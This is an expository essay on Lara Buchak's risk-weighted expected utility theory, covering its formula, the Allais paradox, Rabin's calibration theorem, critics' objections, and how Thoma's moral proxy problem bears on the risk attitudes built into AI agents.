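# Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility as a decision rule for AI

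## What risk-weighted expected utility says

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak set it out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as a rival to expected utility theory, the prevailing account. Both theories start from an agent's values and beliefs, but REU also allows a rational agent to give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. Designers of AI agents must also decide whether to allow this, because an agent needs a rule for choosing among risky actions, and the people it acts for are often cautious.

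### From expected utility to risk weights

Decision theorists treat an act as a gamble: what comes of it depends on the state of the world. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent values it, and a probability, a number for how likely the agent thinks it. The description of an outcome takes in everything the agent cares about, so the utility of a job already covers its tedium as well as its pay. The expected utility (EU) of a gamble g with outcomes x₁ to xₙ is the average of these utilities, with the probabilities as weights:

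EU(g) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility (EU). The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes carry information.

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of someone choosing between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The stable job has utility 4 for certain. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). Its EU is 0.2 + 2 + 1.74 + 0.07 = 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4, so an agent who maximizes EU takes the start-up.

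Buchak then computes the same number another way. She starts from the worst case, in which the start-up is certain to yield at least utility 1. It has a 0.8 probability of yielding at least 3 more than that, a 0.3 probability of at least 2 more again, and a 0.01 probability of a final 1. The sum is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1, which is again 4.01. This form makes it easier to see EU's assumption that each possible gain gets a weight exactly equal to the chance of getting it. Someone who cares most about guarantees might value a gain that comes in only 30 per cent of cases at much less than 30 per cent of its full value.

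REU allows this. It passes each of those chances through a risk function, r, before multiplying. Order the outcomes from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then:

REU(g) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

If r(p) = p, the rule reduces to EU. If r is convex, such as r(p) = p², the weight on a gain shrinks faster than its probability, and Buchak calls the agent risk-avoidant. A concave r, such as the square root of p, makes the agent risk-inclined. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 3.10 and the agent takes the stable job. With the square root, the start-up is worth 4.88.

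The formula can also be written in a more familiar form, as a weighted average of outcomes. Easwaran (2026) recommends this version in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. The weight of an outcome is r applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus r applied to the chance of doing strictly better. For the start-up, with r(p) = p², the weights are as follows.

| Start-up | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this much | That chance squared | Weight of the outcome |
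|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Very successful | 6 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.0899 |
| Amazing success | 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Failure is weighted at nearly twice its probability, and amazing success at a hundredth of its probability. An outcome's weight depends on how it ranks from worst to best, so economists call theories of this type rank-dependent.

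When r(p) = p², REU can also be described without weights, as the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from the same gamble. This is because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. The risk-avoidant agent above therefore values the start-up as an EU maximizer would value joining two such start-ups, with independent outcomes, and keeping the worse result.

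The *Precis* requires that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1 and that r never falls as p rises. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, and Easwaran both state a stricter version, on which r is continuous and always rising. An r that always rises meets a requirement that Buchak, as Easwaran explains, places on reasoning from ends to means: any possible improvement must count for something, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. An r that is 0 everywhere except at p = 1 violates this requirement. An agent with this function considers only the worst outcome, so it is indifferent between nothing for certain and a coin-flip between nothing and $100.

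A coin flip shows how much an outcome's rank, from worst to best, matters in REU. In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed considers an even bet that wins or loses $1, for an agent who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². The REU of the bet is −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Reducing the loss by 67 cents would make the bet acceptable, but doing so by raising the prize instead would take an extra $2.

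### Why a bending utility curve is not enough

A person is risk-averse about money if they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Expected utility theory can explain this preference only by diminishing marginal utility, with each further dollar worth less than the one before. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak objects that this conflates two kinds of people. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 in hand than risk ending with nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin-flip between $0 and $100, but only Alice does so because of what money is worth to her. REU represents her reason in the utility function and Bob's in the risk function. With r(p) = p², Bob values the coin-flip at $25.

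Although the two choose alike, the difference between them matters even to a defender of expected utility who thinks a theory of choice need not explain the reasons for choices. The economist Matthew Rabin showed why in 2000, with what he called a calibration theorem. Suppose an agent would refuse a fair coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If diminishing marginal utility is the whole explanation, the agent must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. Similar results follow even if the agent refuses the small bet only within a range of wealth. An agent that turns down a flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever its lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, turn down one between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670.

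An illustrative calculation for the first case shows where the absurdity comes from. Let L be the utility the agent would lose with the $100 at stake. Since the agent refuses the bet, gaining $110 must be worth less than L. The agent would also refuse if it were $110 richer, so if its utility curve never bends upward, the next $110 must be worth less than ten elevenths of the previous $110. The same holds for every further $110, so the total utility of all possible gains is less than 11L. By similar reasoning, ten successive losses of $100 reduce utility by more than 14L, so no possible gain makes up for losing $1,000. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose wealth makes no difference to the gambles it accepts, meets the theorem's condition if and only if it refuses the small bet once.

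A risk function avoids that problem because it does not need utility to curve over amounts as small as $100. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the agent accepts a coin-flip only if the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, whatever the size of the bet. It refuses to risk $100 to win $110, but it will risk $1,000 to win more than $3,000.

Rabin's theorem undermines the idea that diminishing marginal utility explains everyday caution by itself, but it does not single out Buchak's explanation as the replacement. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt points out that the theorem needs the small bet to be unattractive at every level of wealth, or across a very wide range. Applied to one person at one time, that becomes a claim about what the person now prefers for imagined cases in which they are far richer. Armendt would take the $110 bet if he had another $100,000, and he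 doubts that many people's present preferences meet the condition. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* reports that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many theories that depart from EU. Rabin himself suspected that part of people's caution over small bets comes from loss aversion, a tendency to feel losses from one's present position more keenly than gains. REU does not take a present position into account, since it ranks outcomes from worst to best without marking any of them as a loss.

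Armendt also worries that the risk function depends only on probability, so it cannot respond to the size of the stakes. He compares a gamble between plus and minus 10 units of utility, where 10 is about the value of an unexpected $100, with one between plus and minus a billion, where the bad outcome is something like slow death by torture. Under REU, the same r must apply to both. Since the payoffs are already in utility, the shape of the utility curve cannot justify extra caution in the second case, and Armendt asks why it should be irrational to be more careful there. Expected utility theory is stricter still, since it allows only r(p) = p, but the question arises more naturally for REU because it allows different attitudes to risk.

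### The Allais paradox

Rabin's argument needs a pattern of refusals. The French economist Maurice Allais found in 1953 that two choices are enough to put people outside expected utility theory. A lottery with a hundred numbered tickets gives four gambles:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
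| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because L1's prize is five times as large and a 10 per cent chance feels about the same as an 11 per cent chance. Most people also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 is certain to make them millionaires.

No utilities can make both choices maximize EU. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. To prefer L1, the agent needs 0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ to exceed 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, which reduces to 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁. To prefer L4, it needs u₁ to exceed 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, which reduces to the reverse inequality, 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

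The clash comes from the sure-thing principle, a part of expected utility theory under which a result common to both acts should not affect the choice between them. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for both gambles in each pair. On the other tickets, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. So under the principle, anyone who picks L1 over L2 should pick L3 over L4.

REU can account for both choices. If the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then L4 is worth 1, while L3 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. L1 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, while L2 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121. An extra percentage point of probability counts for much more near certainty, since raising p from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to r(p), while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021.

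The result also depends on these utilities. If every dollar counted equally, the prizes would have utilities 0, 1 and 5, L3 would be worth 1.0201, and the agent with r(p) = p² would take the gamble. With that risk function, the agent makes the Allais choices only if $5 million has between about 1.2 and 3 times the utility of $1 million. An agent can have both a curved utility function and a convex risk function, and with this r it needs both to make those choices.

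Some defenders of expected utility reply by describing the outcomes in more detail. They say the $0 in L3 is worse than the $0 in L1 because it comes with the regret of having passed up a sure million. Once the description includes this regret, the contradiction disappears. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records the standard worry that if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever preferences violate the theory, the theory may not rule out any preferences.

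### Risk attitudes as part of choosing means

Buchak argues that people not only make the Allais choices but may be right to. Her argument starts from the purpose of decision theory, which she takes to be making precise the reasoning by which an agent picks means to its ends. Utility represents how much the agent values each end, and probability represents how likely it thinks each act is to bring each end about. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that these two together don't settle which act the agent should choose. Suppose that one act guarantees something fairly good and another offers a chance of something much better. Two people could agree on every value and every probability and still disagree about which act serves their aims best, because one cares more about a good minimum and the other about a high maximum.

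Expected utility theory requires everyone to choose the same strategy, which is to go by the average and ignore the spread. Buchak asks what justifies this requirement, given that the theory leaves values and beliefs largely up to the agent. On her account, r "measures how an agent structures the realization of his aims", and is neither a belief about how things will go nor a desire for safety.

Much depends on whether the third judgement is really separate. A critic can hold that utility, properly understood, already reflects how much a good is worth having at a risk, so someone who has fixed their utilities has no strategy left to choose. Many decision theorists do define utility this way, as whatever quantity an agent's preferences show the agent to be averaging. Buchak cannot answer them simply by citing Bob's report that all dollars are equally good to him. The Allais choices support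 her better, because no assignment of utilities reproduces them, yet the person who makes them can give a coherent account of what they are trying to achieve.

### The representation theorem

Buchak also relies on a representation theorem. Such a theorem starts from preferences among gambles, which an observer can at least partly see, and shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as though it were applying a particular formula. Leonard Savage proved the classic one for expected utility in 1954. Buchak proves that an agent whose preferences obey a weaker set of axioms counts as maximizing REU, with a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. She builds on results by Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker and by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler.

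Buchak weakens expected utility theory's axiom about trade-offs. Suppose an agent thinks that $10 more if a coin lands heads exactly makes up for $20 less if it lands tails, in a gamble where heads is the worse result. Expected utility theory requires the same trade-off to hold in a gamble where heads is the better result. Buchak requires it to hold only among gambles that rank the events in the same order. For example, an agent with linear utility and r(½) = ⅓ is indifferent between ($10 on heads, $50 on tails) and ($0, $70), because the worse outcome gets twice the weight of the better one. But it prefers ($100, $70) to ($110, $50), because the $20 loss now falls on the worse outcome. Another axiom keeps the agent's probabilities fixed when prizes are assigned to different events, so its risk avoidance can't be explained as pessimism, where it thinks bad results are likelier because they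 are bad.

The theorem moves the dispute to the axioms, but it does not settle whether an agent that breaks the stronger one is irrational. Critics maintain that breaking it exposes an agent to avoidable losses over a sequence of choices. The theorem also does not give a way to infer the functions from someone's behaviour. Neth points out that betting odds, the usual measure of belief, mix belief with attitude to risk. A person who pays at most 10 cents for a coin-flip worth a dollar may know that the coin is fair. Neth's remedy is to look first for an event where the person is indifferent between winning the prize if it happens and winning the prize if it doesn't. Such an event must have probability ½ for them, so the price they will pay for a bet on it gives r(½). Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak's theorem, like Savage's, needs an implausibly rich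 stock of possible acts and cannot handle cases where the act itself changes the probabilities of the states.

### Predecessors, and the same formula in machine learning

The rule Buchak presented in 2013 has the same mathematical form as one John Quiggin published in 1982 under the name anticipated utility. Quiggin meant his rule to describe how people choose, and he took the probabilities as given. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 kept utility linear in money and represented attitudes to risk entirely through the function of probabilities. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a related rule, Choquet expected utility, which weights events directly and so does not need probabilities. The later version of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory also weights outcomes by rank. Buchak added the claim that such weights can be rational, and a theorem that separates them from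 the agent's beliefs.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, researchers use Yaari's version of the formula under the name "distortion risk measure". They apply it to total reward instead of utility, which amounts to making utility linear. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2025)* defines a distortion function as one that never decreases and equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, the same conditions that the *Precis* puts on r, and uses it to train systems with standard methods. The paper also proves that if one distribution of rewards scores at least as high as another under every distortion function, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of reward. A high score under a single function doesn't guarantee this. Other researchers give more weight to good outcomes. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using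 Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model produce several answers and score the set by its best member, averaging over many possible reward functions to encourage variety. For a single reward function and two answers, this is the formula with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², which scores a gamble by the better of two draws, whereas Buchak's risk-avoidant agent considers the worse.

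## Is it rational to weight outcomes by risk?

Buchak's theorem doesn't settle whether an agent that breaks the sure-thing principle is making a mistake. The argument for the principle is simple. If someone would prefer act A to act B after learning that an event had happened, and would be indifferent between them after learning that it hadn't, they can choose A now without waiting to find out.

Buchak denies that this follows, because on her view a part of a gamble has no fixed value apart from the whole. A small risk of getting nothing removes a guaranteed win if the remaining tickets all pay $1 million, but not if they pay nothing, since a win was never guaranteed. She accepts weaker principles, such as that an agent should never prefer an act that does worse in every state of the world, but Briggs explains in the review of Buchak's book that none of them entails the sure-thing principle.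 A critic therefore has to show that giving up the sure-thing principle leads to something Buchak would call irrational.

### Paying to be bound

Briggs attempted this in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), using the characters Eulalie, who maximizes EU, and Rhoda, who maximizes REU with r(p) = p². The Allais gambles can illustrate the problem, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Rhoda must choose between L4, a sure $1 million, and L3, which she values at 1 and 0.9901 respectively. Before she chooses, she will learn whether the winning ticket is one of the eleven on which the two gambles differ. If it is, L3 gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which she values at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she will choose it over the sure million. If it isn't, both gambles pay $1 million.

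Rhoda can foresee that she will end up with L3, which she now values at 0.9901, unless she binds herself to the sure million. If she can do that for a fee of 0.005, she will pay it, because the million minus the fee is worth 0.995. She then gets 0.995 whichever ticket wins. Her strategy is dominated, because if she had kept the fee and taken the million when the time came, she would have had 1 whichever ticket won. In Briggs's version, Rhoda turns down free information that comes with a small bonus. Eulalie never has this problem, since her value for a plan is the average of the values she would give it after learning each possible piece of news.

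In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that REU sometimes permits an agent to choose a strategy dominated by another available strategy, and the second is that choosing such a strategy is irrational. She accepts the second and disputes the first. Her answer depends on how an agent makes choices over time, and she considers three methods of doing so.

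A naive chooser takes the next step in the plan it now likes best and ignores what it will want later. If naive Rhoda starts with L3, she will pay 0.005 to exchange it for the sure million, then swap back if she learns that the winning ticket is among the eleven. She would have been 0.005 better off in every state if she had done nothing. Buchak agrees that this is irrational. A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, so resolute Rhoda stays unbound, takes the million and gets 1, which Briggs does not dispute.

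Buchak and Briggs disagree about the sophisticated chooser, who predicts its own later choices and treats them as fixed. The Rhoda who pays the fee chooses this way. Buchak holds that the better strategy was never available to her, because there is no moment at which she can choose the whole sequence of staying unbound and then taking the million. On this view she does nothing wrong, just as someone without a coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price for a baseball ticket. Briggs replies that the strategy is available because Rhoda can take each step and so get the result, even if she can't choose all the steps at once.

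Buchak answers that this objection combines two incompatible pictures of an agent. On the first, an agent is a series of momentary selves, and my relation to my future self is much like my relation to other people. I can bribe it, persuade it or restrict its options, but I can't choose for it. Rhoda's loss is then like that of two players who each respond as well as they can to the other, and both end up worse off than they needed to. On the standard view in game theory, neither player is irrational. On the second picture, the agent is the whole person over time. The better strategy is then available to Rhoda, who has no reason to treat her later choices as fixed and should choose resolutely. Buchak concedes that her theory can't be combined with both sophisticated choice and the claim that rationality forbids dominated plans over time.

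This is enough to block a proof that Rhoda is irrational, but both pictures have problems. Players in a game usually end up with a bad result because they want different things, but the earlier and later Rhoda have the same utilities and the same risk function, and they disagree only because the later one has learned a piece of news. Resolute Rhoda avoids the loss, but she has to take an option worth 1 when the alternative is now worth 1.65 by her own rule. In effect she applies REU once, to complete plans, so the theory needs an account of when she does this.

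A similar dispute concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss or pass up a certain gain. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which Jacob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². He will pay at most 9 cents for a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3, but he needs at least 51 cents to take the other side of it. One bookmaker offers to sell him the bet for 10 cents, and another offers to buy it from him for 50. If he considers each offer separately, he refuses both and misses a certain gain of 40 cents. Buchak replies that if Jacob knows about both offers, he will take both, because REU requires him to evaluate them together. If he doesn't know about the second, he may refuse the first, but he never knowingly turns down a certain gain. This reply works provided that Jacob always considers a bet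 alongside everything else he holds or expects to be offered.

### Could expected utility absorb the risk?

Another line of criticism questions whether Rhoda's choices require a new theory, without disputing the choices themselves. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He counts the gamble as part of the outcome, so that $1 million won in a risky gamble is a different outcome from $1 million received for certain. He then divides each utility level's total contribution to the gamble's REU by the probability of that level. This gives each redescribed outcome a new utility, and the probability-weighted average of the new utilities equals the original REU.

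Buchak had argued in her book that no such scheme could work. Redescription without limits rules out almost nothing, and if the new utility depends instead on an outcome's place in the order, ties cause trouble. Two outcomes with utility 5 can stand in either order, and in one of Buchak's examples the same outcome gets a new utility of 6 in one order and 5 in the other. Pettigrew avoids this by pooling outcomes of equal utility, and Buchak grants that he has answered her objection. She has another, which she illustrates with a gamble like this one:

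| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| New utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| New utility if every original utility is 3 lower | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| New utility if every original utility is 5 lower | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first set of new utilities averages to 4.14, exactly the gamble's REU for Rhoda, but it ranks the best outcome last. The zero of the original scale is arbitrary, so moving it should make no difference, yet it changes the ranking. The best outcome is last in one row, second in the next and first in the final one, although all three rows represent the same preferences. So if there is any fact about how Rhoda ranks the richer outcomes, the new utilities don't reflect it. In REU, by contrast, each component corresponds to something recognizable in her choices. Utility corresponds to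 the trade-offs she accepts among gambles that rank events in the same order, probability to which event she would rather bet on, and the risk function to how much she will give up elsewhere to improve a result of a given probability.

Pettigrew has shown that risk-weighted and orthodox expected utility theory can agree on every choice, and Buchak has shown that his version describes the chooser less well. Neither result counts against Rhoda. If Pettigrew is right, her preferences are rational by the orthodox standard. Briggs's problem remains under his redescription, because being bound to the million and taking it freely are both riskless and so keep their utilities of 0.995 and 1.

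Pettigrew also has an argument that does count against Rhoda, which treats the value an agent assigns to an act as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Suppose there are two bets on a coin flip. One pays 100 units of utility on heads and 0 on tails, and the other pays 100 on tails and 0 on heads. Eulalie values each bet at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors of Eulalie's two estimates add up to 5,000 and those of Rhoda's add up to 6,250, so Rhoda's estimates taken together are always further from the truth.

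Buchak points out that this does not lead Rhoda to choose a dominated act. She also denies that the value of an act is an estimate. On her view, it ranks the act as a means to the agent's ends, and an agent who cares more about the worse states will not treat errors in those states as equal to errors in the better ones. Buchak seems to me to have the stronger argument here, because adding up the errors with equal weight assumes the equal treatment of good and bad states that she rejects. But she concedes that on her theory we can't describe an agent as trying to estimate the values of acts accurately, in the usual sense of accuracy.

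### When the prizes are themselves gambles

Rhoda can't always break a decision into pieces, because the value of part of a gamble depends on the rest. Briggs gives the example of a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Eulalie can work out an average for each possibility and combine the averages in any order. Rhoda can treat the cursed and uncursed cases separately, because every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, but she can't do the same for the cases with and without a topping, because their outcomes overlap in the ranking. Buchak accepts that Rhoda has fewer shortcuts, but thinks the ones she keeps are the sensible ones, because she should first consider whether the yogurt is cursed.

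Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg use this feature to object to the main evidence for the theory. Nobody values money for its own sake, and a million dollars is itself a gamble over how the rest of one's life will go. REU has to be applied to the final outcomes rather than to sums of money, so they replace each Allais prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the utility that Buchak gave the prize.

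Rhoda in effect values a gamble by the average of the worse of two draws from it. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the worse of two draws from a single curve falls 0.113 below the centre on average, so the value of the "sure" million drops from 1 to 0.887. L3 loses less. When its two draws land on different prizes, the worse draw almost always comes from the lower prize, and the uncertainty within each curve averages out. The uncertainty therefore lowers L3's value only when both draws land on the same prize, which happens about 80 per cent of the time. L3 drops from 0.9901 to 0.900, so Rhoda now prefers it to the million. She still prefers L1 to L2, so she chooses exactly as Eulalie does.

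Changing the risk function doesn't help much. Buchak reports Thoma and Weisberg's finding that at a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no function of the form r(p) = pˣ produces the Allais choices. At 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 produce them. But a standard deviation of 0.1 makes it almost certain that life with the million will be better than life without it, which ignores the chance of illness, accident or ruin.

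Buchak first tries to repair the model. She thinks $5 million is probably worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people, so she lowers its utility to 1.3. She also skews the curves. A million dollars makes the worst lives rarer, so its curve should have a long tail only on the bad side, and the curve for $0 should have one only on the good side. With r(p) = p² and a spread parameter of 0.17, the model again produces the Allais choices, and the life with the million now has a 0.003 chance of falling below 0.5.

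I don't think this solves the problem. Because these curves are so skewed, a parameter of 0.17 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.106, close to the value Buchak agreed was too small. By my calculation, the chance in the model that the millionaire's life is no better than the average life without the money is still about three in ten million.

Her other reply is that people should take the Allais problem at face value. Someone who answers a trolley problem by saying they would shout a warning has not accepted the set-up, and people facing the Allais problem should likewise treat $1 million as simply a good result. She cares about the reasoning the problem brings out. She cites a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, in which about 40 per cent of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80 per cent picked the argument for those choices as the more logical of two. In a second experiment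 the figure was 50 per cent. In a smaller study by Adam Oliver, with health outcomes in place of money, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices. Of the seven who explained both choices, only two gave reasons that pointed purely to rank-dependent weighting, two seemed to be reacting to gains and losses from a shifting starting point, and three gave a mixture.

Some people do reason as Buchak describes, and REU captures that reasoning. But she concedes that if people really face the complicated version of the problem, the reasoning doesn't apply and REU doesn't support their choices. This is a large concession, because nearly every choice outside thought experiments is the complicated version. REU could still be the right account of rational choice, but it would justify much less ordinary caution than the simple examples suggest.

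### A coin toss between equals

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, but they reject her replacement, REU, because it violates an axiom called Betweenness. Under this axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between taking either one and letting a random device choose between them.

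Rhoda weights outcomes by squaring the probability of doing at least that well. She therefore values a sure 1 at 1, and a 50 per cent chance of 4 (otherwise nothing) at 0.5² × 4, which is also 1. A fair coin toss between these options gives her a ¼ chance of 0, a ½ chance of 1 and a ¼ chance of 4. The toss has an REU of 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, so she would give up as much as a quarter of a unit of utility to avoid a toss between two options she values equally.

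Buchak's answer to Briggs can be extended to this case. Before the toss, Rhoda faces a single gamble with its own minimum and spread, and she has no reason to value it as if she already held one of its parts. But the violation is harder to accept than the Allais choices, because people who make those choices can point to a guarantee they want to keep. Rhoda ranks the toss below the 50 per cent gamble even though the toss is less likely to leave her with nothing.

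Williamson and Bottomley propose weighted-linear utility theory instead, a rule that economists developed from the late 1970s. It gives each outcome a weight, w, that depends on what the outcome is and not on its rank:

V(g) = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

If bad outcomes have larger weights, the agent is cautious. Suppose w is 3 for an outcome of 0 and 1 for an outcome of 4. The 50 per cent chance of 4 is then worth (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1, as it was for Rhoda, but the coin toss between it and a sure 1 is now also worth 1. In general, if two gambles have the same value, any mixture of them has that value too. This is because V is the number at which the weighted gaps above and below it cancel out, and if they cancel at the same number in both gambles, they also cancel there in any mixture.

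Unlike EU and REU, the rule also lets an agent's caution depend on the stakes. This addresses Armendt's worry, because a catastrophe can be given many times the weight of a minor loss.

It can also produce the Allais choices. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 2 and the two prizes have equal weight, getting nothing must have more than ten times the weight of a prize. At 11 times the weight, L3 is worth 0.991, just below the sure million's value of 1, and L1 is worth 0.020, more than L2's 0.011.

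But the rule still violates the sure-thing principle, so Briggs's problem recurs elsewhere. An agent with these weights prefers L1 to L2. If it learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, it values L1 at 0.95 and L2 at 1, and wants to switch. If it foresees this, it will pay a small enough fee to bind itself to L1, even though it could have kept L1 for free.

Unlike REU, weighted-linear utility also allows a better prize to make a gamble worse, if the weights fall too quickly as prizes improve. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10, with weights of 1 on both, is worth 5. Replacing the 10 with a 20 that has a weight of 0.2 lowers the value to 3.3. A defender of the theory has to restrict the weights to rule this out. Preferences also determine less about the agent than they do in Buchak's theory, because different utility functions, with different relative gaps between outcomes,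 can represent the same choices if the weights change to match.

The objections from dominated strategies, inaccurate estimates and Betweenness concern rationality itself. I find the Betweenness objection the most troubling because it assumes nothing about how an agent should treat its future choices. Losing the shortcuts is only a disadvantage of being an agent like Rhoda. So is her need to bind herself, if Buchak is right about which strategies are available. Thoma and Weisberg's objection doesn't show that Rhoda is irrational either, but it weakens the case for the theory by making her choices harder to tell apart from Eulalie's.

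## Whose attitude to risk should an AI follow when it acts for people?

Suppose Buchak is right that Rhoda, who weights risk, and Eulalie, who maximizes expected utility, can both be rational. Anyone who chooses on Rhoda's behalf then has to work out what she wants, how likely each act is to bring it about, and whether to be as cautious as she is. Doctors, financial advisers and the designers of AI agents already face this last question.

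Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that standard AI design already builds in an attitude to risk. Designers put the agent's goals, and the trade-offs between them, into an objective function that scores each outcome. They then program or train the agent to maximize the expected score, which makes it risk-neutral about the goal. The agent can be cautious about money if each further dollar adds less to the score, but it can't be cautious about the score. If its goal is to save lives and every life counts equally, it will be indifferent between a 2 per cent chance of saving fifty people and saving one for certain.

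Thoma argues that whether this design is right depends on whom the agent stands in for. It might be the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the driver of a car, or whoever controls many agents at once, such as the company that designs them or a regulator. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

### One rescue or a hundred

In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will save one person for certain. At Accident 2 it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses Accident 2, where it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many people, given time to reflect, would choose Accident 1, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral.

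Rhoda would agree with them. If utility is the number of lives saved and r(p) = p², a 50% chance of saving three lives is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the value of 1 for saving one life for certain.

A designer, however, settles how the centre will act in every such emergency. Over a hundred of them, always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that the safe policy would now be unreasonably cautious. An illustrative calculation shows that Rhoda changes her mind long before the hundredth emergency:

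| Emergencies decided as one package | Lives saved by the safe policy | REU of always gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 100 | about 141 |

Rhoda goes by the worse of two draws, so she values a gamble at its average outcome minus half the average gap between the draws. For one emergency, she deducts 0.75 lives from an average of 1.5. Over many emergencies, good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the gap grows roughly with the square root of their number, while the average grows in proportion to it. At a hundred emergencies, she deducts only about 8.5 lives from 150. If the gamble is less attractive, she switches to it later. Thoma also considers a 34 per cent chance of saving three, which averages 1.02 lives. Rhoda would need a package of about 1,600 emergencies before she chose that gamble.

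All this assumes that the emergencies are independent. If a single coin flip decided all hundred gambles, the risky policy would save either 300 people or nobody. Rhoda would value it at 75 and keep to the safe policy. Copies of one AI system share the same training, so they can all misjudge the odds in the same way. A designer therefore has less reason to be risk-neutral than if the copies' decisions were independent.

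### The long run

An individual also makes many risky choices in a lifetime. In an earlier paper, *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) used this to object to Buchak's theory itself. If rational agents evaluate whole courses of action, REU leads to approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. If they may instead take choices one at a time, how cautious they are depends on how they group the choices, and the risk function no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Rhoda takes the sure life if she considers each emergency alone, and gambles every time if she considers three together.

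The objection is awkward for Buchak because she used resolute choice as one of her defences against Briggs. A resolute Rhoda behaves more like Eulalie as her plan includes more independent gambles.

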